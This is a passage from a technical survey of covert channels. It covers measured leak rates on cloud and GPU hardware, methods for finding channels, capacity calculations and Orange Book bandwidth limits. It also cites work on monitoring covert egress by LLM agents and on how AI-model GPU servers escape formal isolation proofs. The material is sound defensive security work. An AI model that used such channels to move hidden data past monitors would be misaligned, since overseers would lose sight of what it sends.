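| Maurice and colleagues, heaviest load | Last-level cache, Amazon EC2 | Virtual machines | 274,000 | 0% |
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Caches of one NVIDIA GPU | Streams in one process | over 4,000,000 | 0% |
| Ahn and colleagues, neighbouring cores | On-chip network, V100 | Streams in one process | 24,000,000 | negligible |
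| Ahn and colleagues, same clusters | On-chip network, V100 | Streams in one process | just under 4,000,000 | about 3% |
| *Spy in the GPU-box* | Cache, multi-GPU server | Separate GPUs | 4 or 32 million, depending on the unit | 1.3% |
| *Beyond the Bridge* | NVLink, two V100s | Separate GPUs | 45,500 | 3.22% |
| *NVBleed*, DGX-1 | NVLink | Separate GPUs, same virtual machine | 60,710 | 1.86% |
| *NVBleed*, Google Cloud | NVLink | Separate GPUs, same virtual machine | 70,590 | 4.78% |
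| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, one counter group | Access counters, GH200 | MIG partitions and containers | 8,500 | 1.5% |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, two counter groups | Access counters, GH200 | MIG partitions and containers | 15,500 | about 5% |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, driver delays | GPU driver, GH200 | MIG partitions and containers | 8,100 | 4% |

The GPU channels tend to be slower where the separation is stronger, but the experiments used different chips and methods, so the table cannot show how much of the difference the separation caused.

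### What the laboratory figures assume

These experiments all start with H and L already running, so the rates exclude the time an attacker would need to get a Trojan horse into a program that can read the secret, which may be the hardest part of the attack.

They also assume that the two programs are on the same machine, and often on particular parts of it. Arranging this in a public cloud takes some work. Wu and colleagues started four groups of 40 virtual machines from two accounts and found two pairs that shared hardware. The condition is easier to meet on a server that one organisation uses for both high and low work, because the organisation may place the programs together itself.

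Other programs running on the same hardware usually slow a channel down. Adding a third virtual machine cut the rate of Xu's channel by more than half and raised its error rate from 5 to 28 percent. Naghibijouybari and colleagues took their best measurements with nothing else on the GPU, although they also showed that H and L could occupy enough of the chip to keep other programs off their cores. The channel that Maurice and colleagues built lost only about a quarter of its speed under the heaviest load and remained free of errors. However, H and L could not agree on which part of the cache to use under that load, so the test succeeded only because the load began after they had agreed.

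The error rates are not all comparable either. *NVBleed* and Nazaraliyev and colleagues count the bits that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn the received message into the original. Maurice and colleagues warn that a low count can mislead, because a single missing bit shifts everything after it. In their test, a few such errors made a picture unreadable. The 8,500 bits per second between MIG partitions is therefore a raw rate, and usable data would arrive more slowly, whereas the 362,000 on EC2 is the rate for usable data.

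These assumptions mostly make the published rates higher than an attacker could expect in practice, but the rates are not upper limits on what the hardware can carry. On EC2, the best demonstrated rate rose from 0.2 to 362,000 bits per second in eight years. Amazon's machines also changed, but much of the gain came from better signalling. A low measured rate may therefore reflect the experimenters' method, and a defender who relies on it could underestimate the channel's capacity by several orders of magnitude.

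## Methods for finding covert channels

A defender has to find every covert channel, whereas the experimenters who measured timing channels needed only one piece of shared hardware to signal through. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all. Between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, researchers developed three methods that at least made the search systematic. All three work much better for storage channels than for timing channels.

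According to Gligor, the analyst looks for a variable inside the TCB, an operation that lets a high program (H) change it, and an operation that lets a low program (L) detect the change. In the disk quota channel, the variable is the amount of free space.

### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes how to search for covert channels using a table. The analyst lists every operation that programs can request and every attribute of the resources that programs share, then marks R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one. An attribute can carry a signal only if it has both marks somewhere in the table, so the analyst can discard the rest.

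Kemmerer's example is a small file system. A process must open a file to read it and lock the file to write to it. A process cannot lock a file that any process has open. For each file, the system keeps an "in-use set", which lists the processes that have the file open, and a flag that shows whether the file is locked. The table below covers four of the eight operations.

| Operation | In-use set | Verdict | Locked flag | Verdict |
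|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open for reading | R, M | Nothing learned | R | Legal channel exists |
| Lock for writing | R | Potential channel | R, M | Potential channel |
| Write | (R) | Nothing learned | R | Same process |
| Check whether locked | (R) | Nothing learned | R | Potential channel |

The marks in parentheses are indirect reads. Checking a lock reads only the flag, but the lock operation sets that flag only after finding the in-use set empty, so the flag depends on the in-use set. In general, if one operation reads an attribute that a second operation modifies, the first also gets an R for everything the second reads. The analyst applies this rule until no new marks appear, a step called transitive closure. Kemmerer shows why this step matters with a login operation that reads the password file and updates a list of active users. Any operation that reads the list therefore reads the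 password file indirectly, so the analyst must check that the list reveals nothing about the passwords.

The analyst then gives each R one of four verdicts. For example, opening a file reads its locked flag. A process that can lock the file can also write to it, and a process that can open the file can also read it, so a legal channel exists because the two could communicate through the file itself. Writing to the file also reads the flag, but the write succeeds only for the process that set the lock, and that process learns nothing from its own action.

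The remaining reads are the potential channels. To use the in-use set, H opens a low file to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0, and L tries to lock the file. The lock operation does not report whether it succeeded, so L then checks the locked flag. Kemmerer counts this channel under the lock operation because L learns nothing from the flag unless it has first tried to lock the file. To use the locked flag, H can lock a high file that L may write to but not read, and L can test the lock.

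The matrix does not show how H and L could synchronise, and Kemmerer concedes that working this out takes imagination and knowledge of the system.

The analyst must do still more to find timing channels. Kemmerer adds an operation that lets a process give up the processor early, which puts an M against the attribute "current process". The attribute is useless as a storage channel, because a process that reads it learns only that it is running. But if the process also has a clock, the attribute can carry Huskamp's quantum-time channel. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, states that the method does not work for timing channels. Gligor's view, which is closer to Kemmerer's example, is that the method applies in principle but offers no specific help. Kemmerer also assumed a single processor running one process at a time, which excludes the contention between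 simultaneous programs that produced many of the fastest measured channels.

### Manuals, specifications and source code

An analyst can fill in the matrix from an English description, a formal specification or the program code. Kemmerer recommends starting early, while the design is still easy to change, and repeating the analysis on the code, because the earlier descriptions cannot reveal every channel. For example, the English description puts no limit on the size of the in-use set, but the code might give it a fixed number of entries, and processes could then signal by filling it.

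Millen recalls that people preferred the matrix to the alternatives partly because they could use it with only a summary of the system's commands, although nobody recommended this. Gligor's guide shows how much such a shortcut can miss by comparing two analyses of three internal variables in Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX with security labels. One was based on the reference manuals, and the other used an automated tool on the source code. The analysis based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations it did connect to the variables, the tool added marks to more than half of the entries.

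These figures cover only three variables and one set of manuals, so they are not a general error rate. But the cause is general, since manual writers explain what an operation does for its user and have little reason to list every internal table it touches.

Formal specifications are more detailed but also have gaps. When analysts compared the specification of Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure computer system, with its code, they found that the specification did not cover a significant amount of the code, including code for auditing, debugging and monitoring performance. The developers considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but its variables could still carry signals.

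### Information-flow analysis

Information-flow analysis examines a program or specification one statement at a time. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) provided the basis for doing this automatically. The analyst assigns each variable a security level, and a tool works out the conditions those levels must meet for each statement to be safe.

The assignment "a := b" copies b into a, so it produces the condition

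level(a) ≥ level(b)

An if-statement is less obvious. Consider "if v = k then w := b else w := c". No statement copies v into w, but if b and c differ, anyone who reads w can tell whether v equals k. The tool therefore requires

level(w) ≥ level(v), level(w) ≥ level(b) and level(w) ≥ level(c)

The first condition would still be necessary without the else branch, because leaving w unchanged also conveys information, as the silent helper did in Asbestos.

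A flow-analysis tool combines the conditions along each path through an operation and passes them to a theorem prover. If the prover cannot prove a condition, the path may contain a covert channel and someone has to examine it. Gligor says this approach misses no flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it analyses. It also works on one operation at a time, so developers can check a new operation without rechecking the others.

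The tool often reports violations that cannot occur. It requires a level for every variable, but the variables behind covert channels have no fixed label, and their level depends on which program is using them at the time.

In Secure Xenix, the operation that creates or finds a message queue stores an option chosen by the caller in the queue's record, and a later call can return a value that depends on that record. The prover cannot show that the second caller's level is at least as high as the first's, because either caller could have any level. But the code checks the caller's access before changing the record and again before returning the value, and those checks block every illegal flow.

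The proportion of false alarms varied widely. In the SCOMP analysis, the prover failed on 68 formulas, of which 14 corresponded to covert channels and 54 were false alarms. In another case, a tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false. About four false alarms for every real channel is acceptable in a thorough search, but a tool that produces more than a hundred in twenty lines would be unusable on a whole operating system, especially since a tired reviewer might dismiss a real flow along with the false ones.

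Millen gives another reason why the tools saw little use. They analysed formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing.

Later work on Secure Xenix applied flow analysis to source code and avoided most of the false alarms by changing the order of the steps. The analysts first worked out which kernel variables programs could change or observe, directly or indirectly. They applied the label rules only once they knew the levels of the files and other objects in each flow. Doing this by hand took two programmer-years. A later tool automatically separated legal from illegal flows, but it needed a separate version of the label rules for each system.

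### Potential and real channels

An analysis can flag a flow as illegal even if an attacker can't use it. Gligor calls a channel "potential" if the analysis finds a variable that H can apparently change and L can apparently observe, and "real" only if someone can describe a sequence of requests that sends information through it.

Some potential channels depend on conditions that never arise. In UNIX, the read and write operations share one internal function, with a setting that selects between them. An analysis of the function alone finds flows for both settings, but a read request can never trigger the flows that occur only during a write.

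In other cases, H can change the variable but not in a way that L can detect. For example, the UNIX operation "fork", which starts a new process, increases a usage count in the system's table of open files but does not add an entry. H therefore cannot use fork to fill the table, but can fill it by opening or creating files, which adds entries.

The channel an operation uses also depends on the state of the system, which H can change beforehand. If H asks UNIX to create a file that does not exist, the number of free file records falls. If the file already exists, UNIX empties it instead, and the number of free disk blocks rises.

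People still have to find these sequences by hand, but Gligor does not consider this the laborious part, because potential channels are usually several orders of magnitude fewer than the flows a tool must examine. However, an analyst who cannot think of a way to use a channel may classify it as harmless when a more inventive attacker might find one.

### Noninterference and unwinding

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer objected that flow analysis requires people to examine many cases that can never happen. They proposed stating what must not happen and then proving that it does not. They modeled the system as a machine that receives commands from users, or from programs acting for them, and returns outputs.

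Let w be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. For a group of users G, let p_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted, an operation known as purging. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

out(w, u) = out(p_G(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′

In other words, the users in G′ see exactly what they would have seen if G had never done anything. The disk quota fails this test. Let w consist of H taking the last free unit of disk space, followed by L asking for a unit. L gets an error. With H's action purged, L's request succeeds. The outputs differ, so H interferes with L. The definition refers only to outputs, so the analyst does not have to identify the quota as a shared resource first.

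The same definition can purge particular commands instead of everything a user does, so a policy can specify exactly which commands must have no effect on which users. Goguen and Meseguer preferred this to the usual practice of exempting trusted programs from the rules altogether, which they considered unnecessarily dangerous.

Checking the definition directly is impractical because it covers sequences of any length. It must cover long sequences because a system might store what H did and reveal it to L much later. Goguen and Meseguer's 1984 unwinding theorem makes it possible to check single steps instead. Two states of the machine are equivalent for L if no present or future output could help L tell them apart. The theorem states that H does not interfere with L if and only if every command from H leaves the machine in a state equivalent for L to the previous one.

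To use the theorem, the analyst decides which variables L can see and treats the rest as L's blind spot. The proof then has three parts:

- Whatever the system returns to L depends only on variables L can see.
- No command from H changes those variables.
- No command from anyone lets a variable in the blind spot affect one that L can see.

The third condition excludes delayed leaks, in which H changes something hidden and a later command copies it into view.

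Gligor and Millen disagree somewhat about how well noninterference analysis works. Gligor credits it with avoiding false alarms. Millen warns that the result depends on correctly dividing what L can see from what it cannot, and that a poor division brings the false alarms back. Both can be right, because the definition is exact but the proof depends on the division the analyst chooses. Gligor also calls the method "optimistic" because it sets out to prove that no interference exists. That suits programs designed to be isolated better than a kernel with many shared tables, where the proof is likely to fail in many places. In 1993, Gligor thought that applying the method by hand to a TCB of significant size might be impractical, and no tool existed to automate it.

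### The seL4 proof

Twenty years later, in *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved such a property for a working microkernel, an operating-system core that provides only basic services such as memory management and message passing. Their proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C that implement the kernel, and a computer checked every step. Krohn and Tromer's proof for Flume covered only a model of the interface.

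The team divided the machine into partitions, each holding a group of programs, and gave every partition fixed turns on the processor. They assumed that all the programs were malicious and cooperating. They then proved a variant of noninterference by comparing two runs of the machine. The runs may start with different secrets in H, but everything L is allowed to learn about is the same in both. After any number of steps, L's partition must still look the same in both. The proof does not use purging, because every partition is allowed access to the schedule, which shows that the others have had their turns.

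Murray and colleagues proved their property for a specification that is shorter and more abstract than the C code, because working directly on the code would have taken a great deal of effort. An earlier project had spent about 25 person-years proving that the code behaves as the specification requires, and they used that result to carry their property over to the code. This took 51 person-months, including 23 spent making the specification more precise. In places it had let the kernel choose between several actions, and the C code might have based a visible choice on secret data.

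The team also found channels that surprised people who had known seL4 for years. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions to use particular objects, and the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. When L deletes its capability, the result therefore depends on whether H still has one. The team closed this channel by requiring the system, at startup, to copy every capability that crosses a partition boundary and keep the copy where no program can reach it. A partition can then never delete the last copy. Another channel came from how the kernel delivers device signals, so the team required systems to turn that feature off.

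The 2013 proof assumed that everything beneath the C code was correct, including the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and about 450 lines of assembly code. If someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between turns, H could leave data there for L, and the proof might still succeed. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that researchers have since proved the compilation correct for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

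Murray and colleagues also had to assume that no device reads or writes memory directly. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions yet covers the hardware that controls such access. GPUs normally rely on direct access to memory, so the proof does not apply to the servers that hold large AI models.

The labour needed for this kind of proof is falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the library behind the Signal messaging protocol, also at the level of machine code. These projects verified libraries, not the separation between programs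 on a shared machine, but they suggest that labour may soon stop being the main obstacle to a noninterference proof. People would still have to specify what L can observe, and a machine-written proof based on an incomplete specification would miss the same channels as one written by hand.

### The search for timing channels

Timing is the most important omission from the seL4 specification, which represents time only as a count of timer ticks that every partition may see. The model treats a memory access served from the cache and one served from main memory as the same step, so no theorem about the model can distinguish them. Murray and colleagues knew of timing channels in their own kernel. For example, a partition can delay the start of the next one by making a request just before its own turn ends. They argued that nobody could fully rule out timing channels on ordinary modern hardware,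 but *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards proofs about timing.

Gligor recommends starting the search for timing channels with the clocks. The analyst should consider every independent source of timing, including the processor and the separate input/output processors, and work out how H could affect what L measures with each. This is harder than listing variables because L can make its own clock by counting steps.

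Most current software tools for detecting timing leaks either run a program many times with different secrets and test whether the running times differ statistically, or examine the code for branches and memory accesses that depend on a secret. Both approaches help protect an honest program, such as an encryption library, from side channels. They do much less against covert channels, because the attacker writes H and can deliberately make its timing depend on the secret. The defender therefore has to examine the platform that H and L share.

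Hardware designers can apply flow analysis to a circuit's description. The description specifies what happens in each clock cycle, so a delay shows up as a different value in a given cycle, and the analysis can trace it like any other flow. This requires the full design, which manufacturers of commercial processors and GPUs rarely publish, so outsiders mostly have to experiment on the finished chip, as the teams that measured GPU channels did. An experiment can prove that a channel exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

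## Calculating how fast a covert channel leaks

The Orange Book requires developers to determine the maximum bandwidth of every covert channel they find, by measurement or engineering estimate. The simplest estimate divides the bits sent in one round by the time the round takes. A more exact method gives the channel's capacity.

### Dividing bits by time

In 1988, Tsai and Gligor proposed a formula for a noiseless channel on a machine that runs only H and L. Gligor gives it as

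B(0) = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

B(0) is the bandwidth. The value of b depends on the encoding and is usually 1, meaning one bit per round. Ts is the average time H takes to set the shared variable, and Tr is the average time L takes to read it and prepare it for the next round. Tcs is the time the processor takes to switch between programs. It counts twice because control passes from H to L and back.

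Gligor works through the formula for Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2, a late-1980s personal computer. The channel uses the inode table, a fixed-size table in which UNIX records each file in use. H sends a 1 by filling the table and a 0 by ensuring it has a free entry, and L reads the bit by trying to open a file. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, closing one takes 0.2 milliseconds, and each switch between processes takes 3 milliseconds. The work in a round also depends on the previous bit, because H does nothing if the table is already in the right state.

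| Previous bit, next bit | H sets the table (ms) | L reads and restores (ms) | Two switches (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 18.0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 6 | 18.4 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 12.2 | 6 | 18.2 |
| 0, 1 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 30.0 |

The average round takes 21.15 milliseconds, so the channel carries 1,000 / 21.15 = 47.28 bits per second. At that rate, a page of 24,000 bits would leak in about eight and a half minutes.

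Averaging the four cases equally assumes that H sends as many 0s as 1s. That is reasonable if both take about the same time to send. If one is much slower, H can leak information faster by sending the slower one less often, and the formula then underestimates the channel's bandwidth.

### Signals of different lengths

The mathematics for this case comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), in which Shannon calculated how much information a telegraph can carry when a dash takes longer than a dot. If there are N(t) possible messages of duration t, choosing one of them conveys log2 N(t) bits. The capacity is the limit of log2 N(t) divided by t as t grows.

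Suppose the channel has symbols that take times t1, t2 and so on, and H may send them in any order. Every message of length t ends in one of these symbols. If the last symbol takes t1, the rest of the message is one of the N(t − t1) messages that fit into the remaining time, so

N(t) = N(t − t1) + N(t − t2) + ...

For long messages, N(t) grows like x^t for some number x. Substituting x^t and dividing both sides by it gives

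x^(−t1) + x^(−t2) + ... = 1

The capacity is log2 x, where x is the largest root of this equation.

Millen applied this method to covert channels. His simplest example is a timing channel in which L's request takes one unit of time if H leaves it alone and two if H interferes. The equation is x^(−1) + x^(−2) = 1, or x² = x + 1, and its largest root is 1.618, the golden ratio. The capacity is log2 1.618 = 0.694 bits per unit, or 69.4 bits per second if a unit is 10 milliseconds.

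The informal estimate is slightly lower. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the average symbol takes 1.5 units, or 15 milliseconds, which gives 66.7 bits per second. *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) shows that H reaches capacity by sending the short symbol 61.8 percent of the time. Sending it more often would save time, but L could then predict more of the message and would learn less from each symbol.

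### Channels whose timing depends on the last bit

The inode table needs a slightly longer calculation because its four rounds take different times. Shannon's paper also covers channels with several states, and Millen adapted that version in 1989. The analyst counts separately the messages that start with the table full and those that start with an entry free. This gives two equations, which combine into

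(1 − x^(−a)) (1 − x^(−c)) = x^(−(b + d))

Here a is the time for a round in which the table stays full, c is the time for a round in which it stays free, and b and d are the times for the two changes between these states. With the times in the table above, a is 18.0, c is 18.2, and b + d is 48.4. The largest root is about 1.0336 per millisecond, which gives a capacity of 47.63 bits per second, less than 1 percent above the informal estimate.

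The difference is much larger for the upgraded directory channel. On the same machine, removing an empty directory takes 180 milliseconds, but a failed attempt to remove one that contains a file takes 3,020. Sending a 0 therefore takes less than half a second, while sending a 1 takes about three seconds. The informal formula gives 0.572 bits per second.

Gligor's printed capacity of 0.512 bits per second for this channel must be a mistake, because H could achieve 0.572 by sending equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and the capacity cannot be lower than a rate H can achieve. Solving the equation with Gligor's timings gives 0.744 bits per second, 30 percent more than the informal estimate. H would reach this rate by encoding the data so that about 79 percent of the bits were 0s.

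Gligor reports that the two methods differed by at most 20 percent on Secure Xenix when 0s and 1s took similar times to send. The difference can be much larger when developers try to slow a channel by delaying only some operations, such as those that return an error. Suppose a 0 takes 10 milliseconds and a delay makes a 1 take a full second. The informal formula, which assumes equal use of 0s and 1s, gives about 2 bits per second, but the capacity is about 4.9 because H can send long runs of 0s and only an occasional 1. A developer who relied on the informal formula would underestimate the remaining leak by more than half.

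Another reason Gligor prefers Millen's method is that it requires the analyst to write down what H and L do in every case, which exposes disagreements about what belongs in a round. Gligor also reads the Orange Book's requirement for formal methods at its highest rating as suggesting this method or a similar one.

### Counters with many possible values

Event counts, such as the numbers a system gives to new processes, offer many more than two symbols. Larger counts carry more bits per round, but H takes longer to produce them.

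Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, calculated the best compromise. To send n bits in one round, H needs 2^n different counts, from 0 to 2^n − 1, so the time for the largest count roughly doubles with each extra bit. Suppose the fixed work in a round takes 50 milliseconds and each increase in the counter takes 1. Allowing every round enough time for the largest count, Shieh's method gives these rates:

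| Bits per round | Largest count | Time allowed (ms) | Bits per second |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 51 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 57 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 15 | 65 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 31 | 81 | 61.7 |
| 6 | 63 | 113 | 53.1 |

Sending five bits per round works best here and triples the rate of the two-valued channel. An analyst who assumed one bit per round would underestimate the rate by a factor of three.

Shieh treats these as "infinite-state" channels that need a separate method, because the count has no small fixed limit. But Shannon's equation still works if it includes one term for every possible count, with times of 50, 51, 52 milliseconds and so on. The terms form a geometric series, and solving the equation gives a capacity of about 83 bits per second. This is about a third higher than Shieh's result, which is a rate that a simple code can achieve. The extra speed comes from using small counts more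 often and moving on as soon as each one is finished.

### How errors reduce the rate

So far L has read every bit correctly. The standard model of a channel with errors is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit has the same probability e of flipping, whether it is a 0 or a 1. Its capacity per bit sent is

C = 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

The quantity h(e) is the uncertainty that remains about each bit after L has received it. Shannon's example is a channel that sends 1,000 bits per second and flips 1 percent of them. Its rate is 919 bits per second, which is less than the 990 left after subtracting the ten wrong bits, because L cannot tell which bits are wrong and would need another 81 bits of information per second to find out.

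At an error rate of 50 percent, the channel carries no information, because L would do equally well by tossing a coin. Subtracting the wrong bits would still give a rate of 500 bits per second.

| Bits flipped | Capacity per bit sent |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.000 |
| 1% | 0.919 |
| 5% | 0.714 |
| 10% | 0.531 |
| 25% | 0.189 |
| 50% | 0.000 |

Adding a third virtual machine to Xu's test system cut the raw rate by less than two-thirds but raised the error rate to 28 percent. If all the errors were independent flipped bits, the usable rate under the formula fell from about 152 bits per second to about 12, a loss of more than nine-tenths.

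Timing channels often have errors that go mainly in one direction, because a busy machine can delay a response but can't speed one up. Moskowitz and Miller added this kind of noise to Millen's channel with symbols of one and two units. In their model, L waits at most two units and then records a 1, so a 1 always arrives correctly, but a 0 turns into a 1 if other programs delay the response too long. If this happens to one 0 in ten, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.447 bits per unit, compared with 0.694 on an idle machine. The loss comes partly from the errors and partly from the extra waiting for 0s that do arrive in time.

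Noise also complicates experiments meant to show that a defence has closed a channel. A common shortcut is to measure how often L guesses the bit correctly and put that accuracy into the formula for the binary symmetric channel. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) explains why this is misleading for a closed channel. In a limited number of trials, L's accuracy will rarely be exactly 50 percent, and a deviation in either direction gives a positive capacity. On average, the shortcut therefore reports a leak where none exists, although the error is only about 0.001 bits per bit sent. The paper instead estimates capacity from how often each combination of sent and received bits occurs. This estimate is exactly zero if the defence makes L's decoder produce the same output every time.

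### Why evaluators assume an idle machine

Other programs can reduce a channel's bandwidth by causing errors and by delaying H and L. Gligor cites an analysis by Tsai and Gligor that put the loss at up to about 75 percent. A 75 percent loss would cut the inode table channel from 47 bits per second to about 12.

Gligor nevertheless tells evaluators to ignore this loss and calculate as if only H and L were running. The loss depends on the type of system and how busy it is, and a workstation with one user may have hardly any competing programs. An attacker can also wait for a quiet period. If the limit is supposed to hold at all times, it should apply to the maximum rate.

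Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) gives a more basic reason, using a machine that stores a single bit. Each user's only command flips the bit. H either flips it or does not, and L then looks at it. If a third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times in between, L learns nothing about what H did, and the capacity is zero. If L knows what the third user did, L can correct for it and receives a full bit each time.

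The machine is the same in both cases, so its capacity depends on what the evaluator assumes about the third user. That user's program might also contain a Trojan horse that cooperates with H and L. The machine violates noninterference in both cases, because noninterference ignores probabilities. Millen proved that noninterference guarantees zero capacity as long as H's actions are independent of everyone else's. The example of the third user shows that the converse is false, since the capacity can be zero even when H interferes with L.

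Evaluators also leave out the time H and L spend synchronising, because the two programs agree on their method privately and nobody can predict it. This again makes the estimate higher than the rate an attacker would achieve.

The evaluator must still choose and time the right operations. Gligor says that between about ten and forty TCB operations can change or reveal a typical UNIX channel variable, and that the evaluator should use the fastest ones that work in the channel. In Shieh's measurements, the operation that changes a file's size takes 0.4 milliseconds to expand a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink one. Only shrinking frees disk blocks, so using the faster time for a channel that depends on freeing them would greatly exaggerate its bandwidth. An estimate that is too high may lead developers to add delays that slow the system for everyone.

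Program switches are hard to time because each one changes the conditions for the next. Gligor suggests repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the smallest value. The results also depend on the processor, disk, caches and amount of memory, so an estimate for one machine may be wrong for another running the same software.

Shieh found that measured maximum rates were lower than the estimates, and attributed the difference to load and noise. Some channels that work by exhausting a resource could not send one bit within a second, because using up the resource slowed the whole machine. For these channels, Shieh considered it enough to measure how long the system took to return the first error, which sets an upper bound on the rate.

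### Adding up several channels

To estimate quickly how much several aggregated channels can carry, Gligor suggests setting the switching time to zero and adding the rates of channels that run in parallel. Without its two switches, a round of the inode table channel takes an average of 15.15 milliseconds, and the rate rises from 47 to 66 bits per second. The higher rate approximates serial aggregation of a large number of variables.

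The total rate of parallel channels is at most the sum of their separate rates, and Shieh shows why it can be lower. When a UNIX program creates a file, the system checks three shared resources in order and stops at the first one that causes an error. H can control all three, but L sees only one of four results: an error at the first, second or third check, or success. Each round therefore carries two bits rather than the three that separate channels would carry. In general, N resources checked in this way carry log2(N + 1) bits per round if all rounds take the same time, so seven resources would carry three bits.

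The Orange Book does not require developers to consider combined channels, although Gligor recommends that they do. Twenty independent channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second could together carry 18.

### Leaks that need a total instead of a rate

A transient channel transfers a fixed amount of data and then disappears. Suppose L can create 1,000 upgraded directories but, unlike in the earlier example, cannot replace them after removing them. H sends one bit through each, so L receives 1,000 bits, more than enough for a 512-bit key.

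This channel's Shannon capacity is zero because capacity is an average over unlimited time, and 1,000 bits divided by an ever longer time approaches zero. The calculation is correct but doesn't help the owner of the key. Gligor says that evaluators must consider any transient channel that can leak a large volume of data, even though its zero capacity might make it seem irrelevant.

What counts as "large" depends on the secret. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes from those that fail only if information escapes continuously at a high enough rate. Capacity is a suitable measure for the second kind. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, likewise argue that capacity alone does not measure how vulnerable a system is, and they supplement it with a "small message criterion".

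Capacity can be misleading even for a channel that never stops. A system might make each use of a channel slower than the last, so that the first bit takes one second, the second takes two, the third takes three, and so on. The rate falls towards zero, so the capacity is zero, but the channel still leaks the whole 512-bit key in 131,328 seconds, or about a day and a half.

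## The Orange Book bandwidth limits and later rules

After calculating a channel's rate, an evaluator must decide whether it is acceptable. A one-page guideline near the end of the Department of Defense's Orange Book suggests three figures to help with this decision: 100 bits per second, 1 bit per second and 1 bit in 10 seconds.

### The three figures and their reasons

Slow channels are less dangerous than fast ones, but forcing a channel below a certain rate often slows the system for legitimate users too. The Department therefore wrote the guideline to give developers an idea of how fast a channel had to be to count as "high" bandwidth.

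The Orange Book set its threshold for high bandwidth at 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It did not seem right to call a computer secure if secrets could leak from it as fast as an ordinary terminal normally produced output. Millen identifies these terminals as ASR-33 teletypes, which were already rare when he wrote in 1999. The comparison makes the leak easy to picture, but a terminal's speed has little to do with how much damage a leak would do. The same reasoning applied to later 9,600-bit-per-second terminals would have raised the threshold almost a hundredfold, although the secrets were no less sensitive.

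Every multilevel computer had some slow channels that were deeply ingrained in its design. Because slowing them further could be expensive, the Department considered channels with a maximum rate below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings.

The Orange Book also accepted that some systems would have to keep faster covert channels to maintain their performance. These systems could still audit the channels by recording the events involved, so that someone could notice a leak and deal with it. The guideline therefore recommends that the trusted computing base (TCB) be able, wherever possible, to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

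The upgraded directory channel in Secure Xenix, described in the previous section, has a capacity of 0.744 bits per second, which is slow enough to accept but fast enough to need auditing. The inode table channel, at about 47 bits per second, is well above the acceptable rate but less than half the "high" rate, and the guideline has no clear rule for channels in this range. Gligor read the guideline more strictly than its wording requires. In his reading, developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where possible, slow the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less where possible, and audit any that still exceed 0.1.

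### What classes B2, B3 and A1 required

The Orange Book graded systems from D, the lowest division, to A, the highest, with numbered classes inside most divisions. Mandatory access control began at class B1, and the covert channel requirements began at B2.

| Class | Channels the developer must search for | Other covert channel requirements |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage | Measure or estimate each channel's maximum rate; be able to audit the events that storage channels use; document the trade-offs in restricting channels and the rates of storage channels that auditing cannot detect; test any methods used to slow channels |
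| B3 | Storage and timing | As B2, plus a monitor that alerts the security administrator when suspicious events pass a threshold and stops them if they continue |
| A1 | Storage and timing | As B3, plus formal methods in the analysis |

None of these requirements sets a maximum rate. They refer to the guideline, but a system with a fast channel could still satisfy their wording if the developer had found, measured and documented the channel and met the auditing rules. Millen writes that there were "never any requirements, just guidelines", and that the National Computer Security Center, which ran the evaluations, kept expanding and revising them. Gligor's guide warned that its account of the policy might be out of date and told readers to ask the Center for the current policy.

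It made sense to leave the number open, because the Center evaluated products without considering where they would be used. A separate official, the accreditor, then decided whether a particular installation could handle classified work. Gligor says that bandwidth limits are outside the Orange Book's scope and that accreditors should set them based on the threats each system will face.

The Orange Book required systems to be able to audit storage channels, but it did not require anyone to turn the auditing on. Gligor says this makes auditing less of a deterrent. Even at B3 and A1, the requirement did not cover timing channels.

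### How Multics earned its B2 rating

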